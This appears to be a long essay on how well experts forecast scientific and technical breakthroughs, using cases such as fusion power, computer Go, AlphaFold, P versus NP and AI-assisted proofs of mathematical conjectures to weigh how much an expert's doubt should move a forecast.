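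The forecasts that failed in the autumn of 2026 amount to little more than one error, because the hundreds of experts and website users who made them all underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. Errors on other subjects or at other times add more evidence. In late 2025, before any of the large mathematical results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that AI's scores on standard tests had already outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. Two misses in the same direction are a better reason to adjust the panel's other forecasts than the miss on the Riemann hypothesis alone.

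### Solutions that experts promised too early

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva by predicting that within two decades somebody would find a controlled way to release energy from nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. Three years later, British researchers announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion, and the laboratory's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters that he was 90% certain. Within months the team found that the neutrons they had taken as evidence of fusion came from a different process. By 1975, when Bhabha's two decades ran out, no fusion machine was close to producing more energy than it used. In December 2022 an experiment in California became the first to release more fusion energy than its lasers had delivered to the target, though the lasers had drawn far more than that from the grid.

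Some fusion forecasts depended on funding that never came. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency published a plan with several dates for a demonstration power plant, each tied to a level of spending. Maximum effort would produce one around 1990 and moderate effort around 2005, but if spending stayed where it was, there would never be one. Congress later spent less than even the lowest of these plans assumed, so nobody did the work that the optimistic dates depended on. Those dates were never tested, though people still quote them as failed promises.

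AI researchers made bolder promises. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction came true in 1997, after 39 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

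As with the sceptics, some of the best-known quotations are doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. A more recent and better-sourced example is Elon Musk's December 2024 statement, quoted in the launch post *Introducing LEAP*, that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. When 2025 ended, AI systems still failed at many things ordinary people do easily.

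In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human intelligence, made over about sixty years. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and experts' dates looked much like those of amateurs. Predicting something about twenty years ahead is convenient because it is soon enough to matter, but the forecaster will seldom have to answer for the prediction.

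At a workshop in 1997, Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, gave attendees a list of possible milestones for computers that recognize speech and asked when each would be reached. He surveyed the same community again in 2003 and 2009. Between the first two surveys the predicted dates slipped by roughly the six years that had passed, so the milestones seemed no nearer. The P versus NP polls show a similar pattern, but speech researchers had new results every year, as their programs made fewer errors and companies sold the software. Soon after the 2009 survey, researchers began using deep neural networks, which cut error rates sharply within about three years. A forecaster who had expected the dates to keep slipping through the 2010s would have been too pessimistic.

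### Which forecasts people repeat

Books and articles collect sceptics' errors because the errors are entertaining. *The Experts Speak* (1984), by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky, consists entirely of confident statements by authorities who turned out to be wrong. The editors left out everyone who was right, which is the selection effect again.

Such a collection would exist even if sceptics were excellent forecasters. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems, each with a 1% chance of being solved in any year, and an expert on each says it will probably not be solved within twenty years. About 818 of these experts will be right. Of the other 182, about 30 will see the solution within three years and provide anecdotes like Wilbur Wright's. A reader who knows only those 30 cases will conclude that scepticism signals an approaching breakthrough, even though more than four in five of the experts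 were right.

Promises of early success are remembered selectively too. People remember Simon because AI took so long, and have mostly forgotten the engineers who promised something in ten years and delivered it in nine. Forecasters who correctly predicted a surprise also get attention afterwards. Mowshowitz credits Matt Schwartz, who won $200 by betting in December 2024 that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Other people have presumably lost similar bets on other problems without anyone writing about them.

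A fair sample would need both the problems and the forecasters to be chosen in advance, and it would have to include every forecast. Each forecast needs a date, a probability and a rule for what counts as a solution. Problems that are still open must stay in the sample, because most of the correct sceptical forecasts are about them. The sample would also include unremarkable forecasts, such as the one for Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023), which covered the period before July 2025. The final forecast, with 87 forecasters, was 0.1%, and no AI system solved one. Early forecasts should count separately from late ones, because a forecast of 0.1% is easy to make shortly before the deadline.

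Gasarch's polls come fairly close to this for a single problem, and the expert panel may do so for AI after more of its questions have closed.

### How large sets of old forecasts scored

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of judges assess every entry in 2002, and they found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, but fewer than half were right in the other fields. Kahn and Wiener were therefore far too confident outside computing and communications.

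In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long set of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong later judged about 42% of those for 2009 true or mostly true, but only about a quarter of those for 2019. Most of the failed predictions described technology that had not yet arrived. The predictions cover only developments Kurzweil expected, so they can show where he was too early but reveal hardly any breakthroughs he missed.

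*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), by Shannon Fye and colleagues, drew on a much wider range of sources. Forecasts that extended measured trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Among the forecasts of events that did happen, about as many put the date too late as too early, which is a reason not to correct every expert's date in the same direction.

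Even these studies omit most of what a forecaster would want to know. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasts and found that most old ones were too vague to score with confidence and gave no probabilities. Nearly all the forecasts in these collections lack a stated likelihood, which makes a hit rate of 45% hard to interpret. That rate would be poor if the forecasters had considered the events very likely, but excellent if they had given them one chance in three.

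## The argument that no individual can foresee every solution

An expert who has to guess when somebody will solve a problem probably starts by asking herself how she would solve it. If she has no idea, she names a distant date. But she is only one of the people working on the problem, and someone else may have an idea that she lacks. Written out in steps, the argument goes:

1. Anyone working on a problem may solve it, and one success is enough.
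2. Each of these people knows only a small part of what all of them know together.
3. So even shortly before a solution, most of them will see no way forward.
4. So one person's failure to see a way forward is weak evidence that the solution is far off.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this argument to AGI in 2017. He argued that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the people with the best ideas know, because they get there first, while everyone else judges the date from average knowledge. He also claimed that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. His main evidence was the doubts of Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, which are less well documented than he assumed.

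Yudkowsky added that experts judge difficulty by the tools they have now. He asked people on Twitter how far back one would have to go for a single computer science graduate to match in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five years. If that was right, a researcher who found something barely possible in 2017 should have expected it to be easy by about 2022.

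Somebody usually sees the solution to a research problem coming before it is finished, so it matters who is likely to see it. If breakthroughs were instead memoryless, like rolls of a die, experts could say "fifty years" until the day before a solution and still have judged the odds correctly.

### How knowledge is spread among researchers

Suppose a proof needs three existing ideas, and each of 1,000 researchers knows a random tenth of the ideas in the field. The chance that a particular researcher knows all three is 1 in 1,000, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does is 63%. If each researcher knew a fifth of the ideas instead, about eight would know all three, and the other 992 would still see no way to prove it. So the third premise follows from the first two, at least in a field like this one.

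Real researchers read the same papers and learn from the same teachers, so they don't pick up ideas at random. Many of them know the popular combinations of ideas, and perhaps nobody knows the unusual ones. They also talk to each other, which makes the second premise weaker in a small, friendly field than in a large or secretive one. And a person may know all three ideas for years without noticing that they fit together.

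Whether the first premise holds depends on the kind of problem. Two amateurs with an AI model could solve a minor Erdős problem, but very few groups could have built the first nuclear reactor, which needed hundreds of tonnes of graphite. When a solution requires a large budget, an outsider who knows what the few capable groups are doing may know a good deal about when it will arrive.

Some famous mathematical problems have recently become more like the reactor case, because a few companies own the strongest AI models. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) describes widespread speculation that these companies have published only a fraction of their results. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that he was "virtually certain" they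 were holding back results that would break some of today's encryption, though he did not know what the results were. If he is right, a leading professor can now have only average knowledge of a problem in his own field.

Henry Yuen's experience shows how little warning even a specialist may get. As a graduate student, he spent a couple of years on quantum parallel repetition. In this problem, two players who share entangled particles play many copies of a game at once, and the goal is to determine how fast their chance of winning every copy falls as the number of copies grows. His 2016 result left part of the problem open. In the summer of 2026, he tried an AI model on it and made little progress. About a month later, OpenAI had a solution, as Yuen (2026) recounts in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*.

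The other example concerns the permanent, a number computed from an n-by-n table by multiplying and adding its entries. In August 2026 OpenAI showed that computing it takes at least on the order of n² log log n steps, which is slightly more than n². Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, called this the result in that month's batch that excited him most. VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, is in effect the claim that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of n. Judging by the August result, researchers had barely begun to approach a proof. Three months later OpenAI and Anthropic had each proved this claim, which many computer scientists had considered well out of reach, according to Axios.

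Both stories come from problems that somebody solved, so they show that the third premise is sometimes true, but not how often.

### Discoveries that several people made

Multiple discovery, in which several people find the same thing independently, seems at first to count against the argument. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both discovered natural selection. In 1934 Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider separately solved the general form of Hilbert's problem about numbers like 2^√2. If several people can reach a solution at about the same time, perhaps anyone who knew the field well could have foreseen it.

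Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries are the ones that need explaining. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases, in which two people or teams made the discovery 179 times, three 51 times and four 17 times. Merton thought many apparently single discoveries would have been multiple too if other researchers had not heard the news and stopped their own work.

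The list contains only multiple discoveries, so it can't show what share of all discoveries they make up, but its ratio of doubles to triples can be compared with what chance would produce. In 1963, the historian Derek de Solla Price compared research to 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples are grabbed by nobody, 368 by one person, 184 by two and 61 by three. Price's model gives three doubles for every triple, and Merton's list has about three and a half. Chance alone could therefore produce a pattern much like the one Merton found, even if no discovery was obvious to the whole field.

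For each apple that two people grabbed, 998 people grabbed something else. Similarly, two or three people can reach a solution in the same year while nearly all their colleagues see no way forward, so multiple discovery is compatible with the third premise. It does count against the romantic version of the argument, in which only one exceptional mind can find a solution and so nobody can foresee it. Several people often have the necessary knowledge, and a forecaster who could question all of them would learn a lot.

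In some of Merton's cases the discoveries were years apart, and these cases directly support the second premise. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and botanists worked them out again in 1900 before they came across his paper. The answer had been in print for 34 years, but most of the people who needed it did not know about it.

The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP were hardly independent, though they look like a clear double discovery, because OpenAI and Anthropic build similar models and were working on similar problems that autumn. The Riemann hypothesis may also have nearly been proved twice. When Alpöge released his proof, the president of the American Mathematical Society announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo, working alone, had nearly reached one too. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that Masullo's version still had substantial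 gaps.

### How far one doubtful expert should move a forecast

The fourth premise is that the evidence is weak, which leaves open how weak it is. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 open problems are near solution, meaning that somebody will solve them within five years. A forecaster who picks one of the 1,000 at random should give it a 10% chance of being near solution.

The forecaster now asks an average expert whether he can see a way to solve the problem. Suppose that such experts see no way to solve 80% of the near problems and 98% of the far ones. (They think they see a way to solve the other 2% of far problems, but they are mistaken or much too hopeful.) That makes 80 near problems and 882 far ones. If the expert sees no way, the problem is one of these 962, and the chance that it is near is 80/962, or 8.3%.

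A member of the leading group is more likely to notice that a solution is coming. If she sees no way to solve a problem in only 30% of near cases, the problems that stump her include 30 near ones and 882 far ones, and the chance that any given one is near drops to 3.3%.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that absence of evidence is still weak evidence, and the arithmetic supports this. If an average expert does see a way, the chance that the problem is a near one rises from 10% to 53%, because 20 near problems and 18 far ones would get that answer. Since a "yes" would raise the forecaster's estimate, a "no" must lower it at least a little. The effect of a "no" is small only because nearly every expert would have given that answer anyway.

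Asking more experts does less to make up for weak evidence when they share the same gaps in knowledge. If twenty average experts all saw no way to solve a problem, and their judgements were independent, the chance that it is near would fall to 0.2%. But suppose that half of the near problems will be solved with an idea that nobody in this circle of experts knows. The experts do no better on those problems than on far ones, but do well enough on the rest that each still sees no way to solve 80% of near problems overall. Twenty negative answers then eliminate nearly all the near problems with familiar solutions, but cannot distinguish the others from far problems. The chance that the problem is near falls to 5.3% and stays there, even if the forecaster asks a thousand more experts from the same circle.

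| Who sees no way forward | Chance that the problem is near |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked yet | 10% |
| One average expert | 8.3% |
| Twenty average experts with a shared blind spot | 5.3% |
| One member of the leading group | 3.3% |
| Twenty average experts who judge independently | 0.2% |

A poll of hundreds of specialists may therefore contain much less information than its size suggests. A few people with different training would be more useful, as would one person from the group that is about to succeed, but outsiders often can't tell which group that is. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the person they asked belongs to it, her doubt lowers the estimate to 7.1% rather than 3.3%. Anyone looking for the best-informed person on quantum parallel repetition in July 2026 might well have asked Yuen.

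These percentages are invented, and the 80% matters most. A forecaster can ask an expert how likely it is that she would already see how to solve the problem if somebody were going to solve it within five years. An engineer on a large project with a published design might answer 90%, and her doubt would then be strong evidence against a solution in that time. A mathematician would probably give a much lower figure for a conjecture that could be settled by a trick from another field.

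### Why the argument does not make a solution likelier

Experts' inability to foresee a solution doesn't imply that one may well be coming, though people sometimes infer this. The argument only limits how far an expert's doubt can move a forecaster. An average expert's doubt lowers a starting probability of 1% to 0.8%, and one of 50% to 45%. A forecaster who thought a solution very unlikely should still think so after hearing the argument, as should one who thought it likely.

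Yudkowsky grants that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right, and he doesn't claim that the argument shows AGI to be near. He objects that many confident long forecasts rest only on the forecaster's own sense of difficulty. If he is right about a particular forecast, the forecaster should return to the starting probability rather than simply swap a late date for an early one.

He tested his suspicion at a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage in the next two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other chose Winograd schemas, sentences where a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were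 then getting 50% to 60% of them right, and this panellist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90% in two years.

The forecast about Winograd schemas seems to have held for its two years, but by the end of 2019 programs were scoring about 90%. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel had no model of how the field would progress. A few seconds of silence at a conference is weak evidence for that, since people also hesitate to make public predictions that others can check. Still, the question is a fair one for anyone confident about a distant date, because someone who can rule things out for ten years should be able to rule out easier things for two.

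### Whether anyone can forecast new knowledge

Some philosophers go much further and hold that nobody can predict new knowledge at all. Karl Popper used this idea against theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict the course of history. As McDonough (2021) sets out in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so none can predict history. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply but could not have known what people would later learn about farming.

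The argument depends mainly on the claim about scientific knowledge. Popper defended it briefly by saying that we can't know today what we will only know tomorrow. He found this convincing, though he admitted it was not a proof, and said he also had a formal proof. He made an exception for limited forecasts, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions.

Alasdair MacIntyre took up one of Popper's examples in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the man describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and realizes that he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to contain it. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists this as one of his four sources of unpredictability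 in human affairs, along with individual choice, the game-like way people respond to each other, and pure accident.

The example shows only that the speaker can't say what the invention will be without inventing it. He could still have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones within ten years. People make this kind of forecast about open problems. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is known, so a forecaster could give a date for a proof without knowing any of its steps.

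MacIntyre also allowed that some inventions are not radically new in his sense. A flying machine, for example, only combines the familiar ideas of a bird and a machine. Acton Institute's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes his argument to challenge some of Bill Gates's technology forecasts, but concedes that much of what Gates described isn't radically new in this sense.

MacIntyre had a further argument about mathematics. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no program could pick out even some of the statements that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But Church's theorem rules out only a procedure that is right about every statement. A program could still be right about some, or give one conjecture a 30% chance and another 2%. Someone with an unpublished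 proof can predict one such result with great confidence.

Vaden Masrani makes a more everyday objection in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* He predicts that the philosopher he is arguing with will either rebut him or publicly change his mind, even though both will presumably learn something in the meantime. People constantly make predictions like this and are often right, so the growth of knowledge can't make all human behaviour unpredictable.

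The physicist David Deutsch defends a version that would matter more to forecasters. He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that when an event depends on new knowledge, we can't even give it a decent probability. Aaronson cited Deutsch when declining to name a date for a proof of P ≠ NP in Gasarch's second poll. He wrote in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll* that he was unsure even of the logarithm of the number of years, so the wait could be decades, centuries or millennia.

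We can turn that answer into probabilities fairly easily. If we spread our belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000 years, tens, hundreds and thousands of years each get a third, and the chance of a proof within twenty years is 10%. Starting the scale at one year or ending it at a million would give a different number. But anyone deciding whether to prepare for a proof will act as if the chance were high or low anyway, and it is better to write the number down where others can criticize it.

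Aaronson has since changed his view. In November 2026, after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, he said for the first time that a solution to P versus NP might be approaching, according to the Romanian news report *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*. If nothing could bear on the probability of a solution, it is hard to see how that week's results could have been a reason to expect one sooner.

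Deutsch has a point that such probabilities are fragile. Famous conjectures had historically been solved at a rate of about 1% a year, but that rate stopped holding in the autumn of 2026 because of AI models whose abilities also depended on new knowledge. A forecaster can allow for this by widening the range, but nobody can say with much confidence how wide it should be.

Taken literally, the claim that new knowledge is unpredictable would also undermine confident pessimism, such as the prediction that a solution is a century away.

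### Perpetual motion

The same argument could be made about perpetual motion machines. Anyone might build one, and each engineer knows only part of what engineers collectively know, so the fact that none of them sees how to do it would be only weak evidence that such a machine is far off. If the argument works as well for perpetual motion as it does for a conjecture, something is wrong with it.

Physicists reject perpetual motion because a machine that did work forever without a source of energy would violate the conservation of energy, which they have confirmed in many other ways. Their rejection doesn't depend on having failed to think of a design. A forecaster who accepts this starts with a probability of something like one in a billion that such a machine will be built, and the fact that no individual can foresee every solution is no reason to raise it.

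Aaronson made the same distinction in a discussion below his poll answers. A reader had compared the belief that P ≠ NP with a tenth-century belief that people would never fly. Aaronson replied that people in the tenth century had seen birds and bats fly. For technologies unlike anything seen before, from quantum computers to perpetual motion, he wrote that one should ask how consistent they are with our best explanations of how the universe works. People with a scientific outlook in the tenth century could have looked for a principle that ruled out flight, but he doubted that they would have found one. Just as birds showed that flight was possible, the human brain shows that physics allows general intelligence, but it doesn't show how long people will need to build AGI.

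In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems: squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle. It had a physical argument against the machines. For the geometry problems it had mostly a long record of bad submissions, since nobody proved that doubling the cube and trisecting an angle were impossible until 1837, or that squaring the circle was until 1882. The academy was right about all four. A record of failure can be evidence of impossibility long before anyone proves it, at least for people who already suspected it.

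### Proofs that known methods must fail

When an expert says she sees no way forward, it matters whether she can name the obstacle. Complexity theorists have done this in unusual detail for P versus NP. They have proved theorems, called barriers, which show that whole families of methods cannot settle it. Aaronson covers the three best known in *My 116-page survey article on P vs. NP*.

Relativization is the oldest known barrier to proving whether P equals NP. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers some fixed kind of question in a single step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that would make P equal to NP if every computer had access to it, and another that would make them different. Many standard proofs remain valid if every computer has access to an oracle. Such a proof would have to give the same answer with either oracle, so it can't settle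 the question.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described the natural proofs barrier in the 1990s. A common way to show that a task needs large circuits is to find a property that most tasks have but no task with small circuits has. If a computer could also check for the property quickly, it could tell random data from the output of a good random-number generator, which would make strong encryption impossible. So if strong encryption exists, proofs of this kind cannot show that P ≠ NP.

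Aaronson and Avi Wigderson identified the third barrier, algebrization, in 2008. By then researchers had found algebraic techniques that got past relativization, but the pair showed that these weren't enough either.

The second premise doesn't apply to a barrier, because a barrier covers everyone who uses the same methods, including people whose ideas the forecaster has never heard of. In the example with 1,000 problems, suppose that known methods are enough for 60 of the 100 near problems and 90 of the 900 far ones. A theorem showing that known methods can't solve the forecaster's problem leaves 40 near problems and 810 far ones, so the chance that the problem is near falls from 10% to 4.7%. An average expert's doubt lowered it only to 8.3%. Anyone with the right training can also check the theorem, but not what an expert has failed to see.

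Barriers have limits too. They show that a new method is necessary, but not how long it will take to find. Fifteen years after the relativization barrier, Adi Shamir completed a famous proof with a technique that gets past it, though for a different question. Barriers may even speed up research by steering people away from hopeless approaches, as the chemists' records saved them from testing a compound twice. The natural proofs barrier also depends on an unproven assumption about encryption.

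Aaronson's own record illustrates the difference between judging what work a problem needs and judging how long it will take. In the poll he wrote that Ketan Mulmuley's approach, which uses advanced geometry and algebra, was the only one that even tried to deal with the biggest obstacle, which is that many problems that look hard have fast solutions, so a proof must tell them apart from the truly hard ones. Aaronson later reported that Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova had proved a "no-go" theorem that substantially changed the outlook for Mulmuley's programme. Even for an easier problem about the permanent, closely related to VP versus VNP, he had feared that the key insights lay in "yellow books yet to be written", meaning advanced mathematics that did not yet exist. Whether or not he was right about the mathematics, he was wise not to predict a date. The proofs of VP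 ≠ VNP came about fifteen years later.

### The form of the argument that survives

Of the three versions, the modest one holds up. If an expert sees no way forward, the forecaster should lower the estimated chance of an early solution, and lower it more if that expert was likely to see one coming. The correction is small for an average expert on a problem that an idea from anywhere could solve, but large for someone inside the leading group or an engineer whose project has no serious rivals.

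Yudkowsky claims that a problem feels the same whether its solution is two years away or fifty. That is true of many people but can't be true of everyone, since somebody has to see the solution first. The claim that we can't assign probabilities to new knowledge fails even when Aaronson makes it, because he revised his expectations when the evidence changed.

It helps to ask experts for their reasons before asking for dates. Two complexity theorists may both say that P versus NP will take another fifty years. If one can't think of an approach and the other can list the theorems that any approach must get around, the second has given the forecaster much more evidence.

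## Signs that a stall is about to end

Outsiders can rarely judge an expert's reasons, so they would benefit from signs that anybody can look up, such as a rising score or a new instrument. A sign is useful only if it is more common in stalls that are about to end than in stalls that continue.

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 open problems are near solution, and that a sign appears in 60 of those 100. If it also appears in 90 of the other 900, a problem with the sign has a 40% chance of being near solution. If it appears in 450 of them, the chance is 12%, barely more than the 10% the forecaster started with. Histories of breakthroughs can show how often the sign appears in problems that are near solution, but not how often it appears in problems that aren't.

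### A number close to a known threshold

To get energy from nuclear fusion, physicists must make the fuel hot and dense enough and keep its heat in for long enough. Multiplying the temperature, density and time gives the triple product, and physicists can calculate roughly how large it has to be. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) collects the values that experiments had reached since the early days of the field. Their *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025) updates the list.

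The triple product was a good early sign at the National Ignition Facility in California, where lasers compress a pellet of fuel. On August 8, 2021, a shot there passed the threshold at which the fuel heats itself and the burn starts to spread. Sixteen months later, another shot released 1.5 times as much energy as the lasers had delivered. By April 2025, eight shots had released more energy than the lasers delivered, and the best had released 4.13 times as much. An earlier forecast was wrong, however. The laboratory had planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012, and its computer simulations had predicted success, but it missed that target.

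Tokamaks, which hold the hot fuel in a ring with magnets, gave a longer false alarm. In 1996 the American machine TFTR set a tokamak record for the triple product. In 1997 the European machine JET set another record by producing about two-thirds as much fusion power as the heating put in. Both records still stood in August 2025. A forecaster in 1997 might reasonably have expected a tokamak to make up the missing third within ten years, but 28 years later none had. JET's campaigns in 2021 and 2023 reached ratios of only 0.33 and 0.37, though Wurzel and Hsu explain that the teams weren't trying for a record. They were testing long pulses for ITER, a much larger machine that was still under construction. Much of the 28-year delay was therefore spent waiting for ITER to be built.

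The triple product can also be high when an experiment is far from breaking even. An experiment at Sandia National Laboratories reached the breakeven value for magnetic machines, but that value assumes a temperature of about 230 million degrees, and the experiment reached about 30 million. A longer confinement time can make up for low density, but neither higher density nor longer confinement can make up for low temperature.

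Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones, had a similar measure. A weaker player starts with extra stones, and one amateur grade is worth about one stone. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, drawing on Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), reports that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* records that the program Zen rose from 1-dan on a popular Go server in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012. The best professionals are at about 9-dan on the amateur scale, by the conversion in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Zen was therefore four stones short of them in 2012, and at one stone a year a program would catch up in 2016.

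In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The forecast from the trend was partly lucky, because progress had slowed after 2012. Experts who gave dates before the match disagreed widely:

| Forecast made in | By | Programs would beat the best players | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of Deep Blue | By 2017 | Experience with chess |
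| Early 2009 | Bob Hearn, Dartmouth College | Around 2041 | Growth in computing power |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2015 | Trend in programs' strength |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | Around 2024 | Judgement |
| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling, University of Alberta | By 2020 | Judgement |

Yamashita, who extended the measured trend, was one year off. Hearn, in *How long until a computer beats a pro*, extended only the hardware trend. A programmer had told him that doubling a program's computing power let it beat its old version 63% of the time, which is worth about half a stone. Gaining one stone therefore took four times the power, or four years of hardware progress, and the program was eight stones short. Hearn admitted that the resulting estimate of 32 years left out better algorithms, but guessed that these would shorten it by only about a decade. He also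 wrote that ten years seemed intuitively reasonable, which turned out to be far more accurate than his calculation.

AlphaGo improved on earlier programs partly because DeepMind spent so much on it. Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, the day before the match with Lee, that 15 to 20 people built it and that its largest version ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. He could find no earlier program that used more than about 36 processors, though Facebook's used 64 graphics chips. On one machine with a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. The one-stone-a-year trend described what small teams could do on small budgets, so no one could have used it to predict when a large company would join in.

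### A new tool

Every two years, teams in a contest called CASP predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Laboratories have already measured the shapes but not yet published them, and judges score the predictions from 0 to 100. DeepMind first entered in 2018, with a neural network called AlphaFold. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who also competed, reported in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that AlphaFold finished well ahead of the second-place team on proteins with unfamiliar shapes.

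People saw at once that AlphaFold's result at the CASP13 protein-folding contest might be a sign that the stall was ending, and some estimated when the problem would be solved. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, the anonymous blogger automatic-ally (December 2018) noted that the score had risen from 40% to about 58% since the previous contest, which left room for only about two more improvements of that size. The contest is held every two years, so two more such improvements would take until 2022. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) estimated that reliable predictions would take about four more years even at AlphaFold's pace. The team behind Foldit, a computer game about folding proteins, wrote in *AlphaFold* that the problem was still far from "solved".

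At the CASP14 contest in November 2020, a new version of AlphaFold scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the proteins. At that level, the remaining differences are about as small as the errors in laboratory measurements, according to IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*. The forecasts that gave dates had predicted success two or three years later than it came, a small error for a problem that biologists had worked on for about fifty years. The contest covered single proteins, though, and predicting how several fit together was still unsolved.

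The arrival of neural networks was a much weaker sign than AlphaFold's first result. Other teams also used neural networks in 2018, and the second-placed team improved only about as much as a typical winner had in earlier contests. A forecaster relying on the arrival of neural networks could not have distinguished AlphaFold from its rivals before the scores came out.

Even a tool that has raised scores may not be enough to solve the problem. Around 2006, Go programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program judges a move by playing many random games from it and counting the wins. Programs improved quickly, partly because the method could take advantage of faster processors, which had made almost no difference to Go programs since about 2000. Then progress slowed again. Programmers needed a second tool, neural networks, which they began to try in late 2014.

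Progress in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, was a longer false alarm. For decades the record temperature for a superconductor had risen by about 0.4 degrees a year. In 1986 physicists found a ceramic superconductor, and by 1988 related materials had raised the record from about 30 to 125 degrees above absolute zero. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the new rate at 5.7 degrees a year. At that rate, a room-temperature superconductor would have arrived around 2017, but physicists were then still far from one that works at ordinary pressure.

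### Partial results and reductions

A partial result brings a solution closer if the eventual proof uses it. In the earlier example of a proof with three hidden lemmas, learning that only the last was missing raised the yearly chance of a solution to 10%. In practice, it is hard to tell which results the eventual proof will use.

The Riemann hypothesis says that all of an infinite set of numbers, called zeros, lie on a certain line. In 1942 Atle Selberg proved that some fixed share of them do. Others raised the proven share to one-third in 1974, two-fifths in 1989 and five-twelfths in 2020. At the pace since 1974, reaching 100% would have taken more than three hundred years, and even then a few exceptions could have remained. In August 2026, Claude's failed attempt to prove the whole hypothesis raised the share to more than two-thirds, three months before the full proof. The sudden large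 gain might have signaled that a proof was near, as decades of small ones had not, to anybody who heard of it and knew that an AI model had produced it.

In 2013 Yitang Zhang made a similar advance on the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 2. He proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million, and within about a year other mathematicians had lowered that bound to 246. A forecaster could have taken the falling number, the new method and the many people improving on each other's work as signs that a proof was near, but the number then stayed at 246 for more than a decade. Specialists had not expected these methods to prove the conjecture, because they knew that an obstacle called the parity problem keeps methods of this kind from reaching 2.

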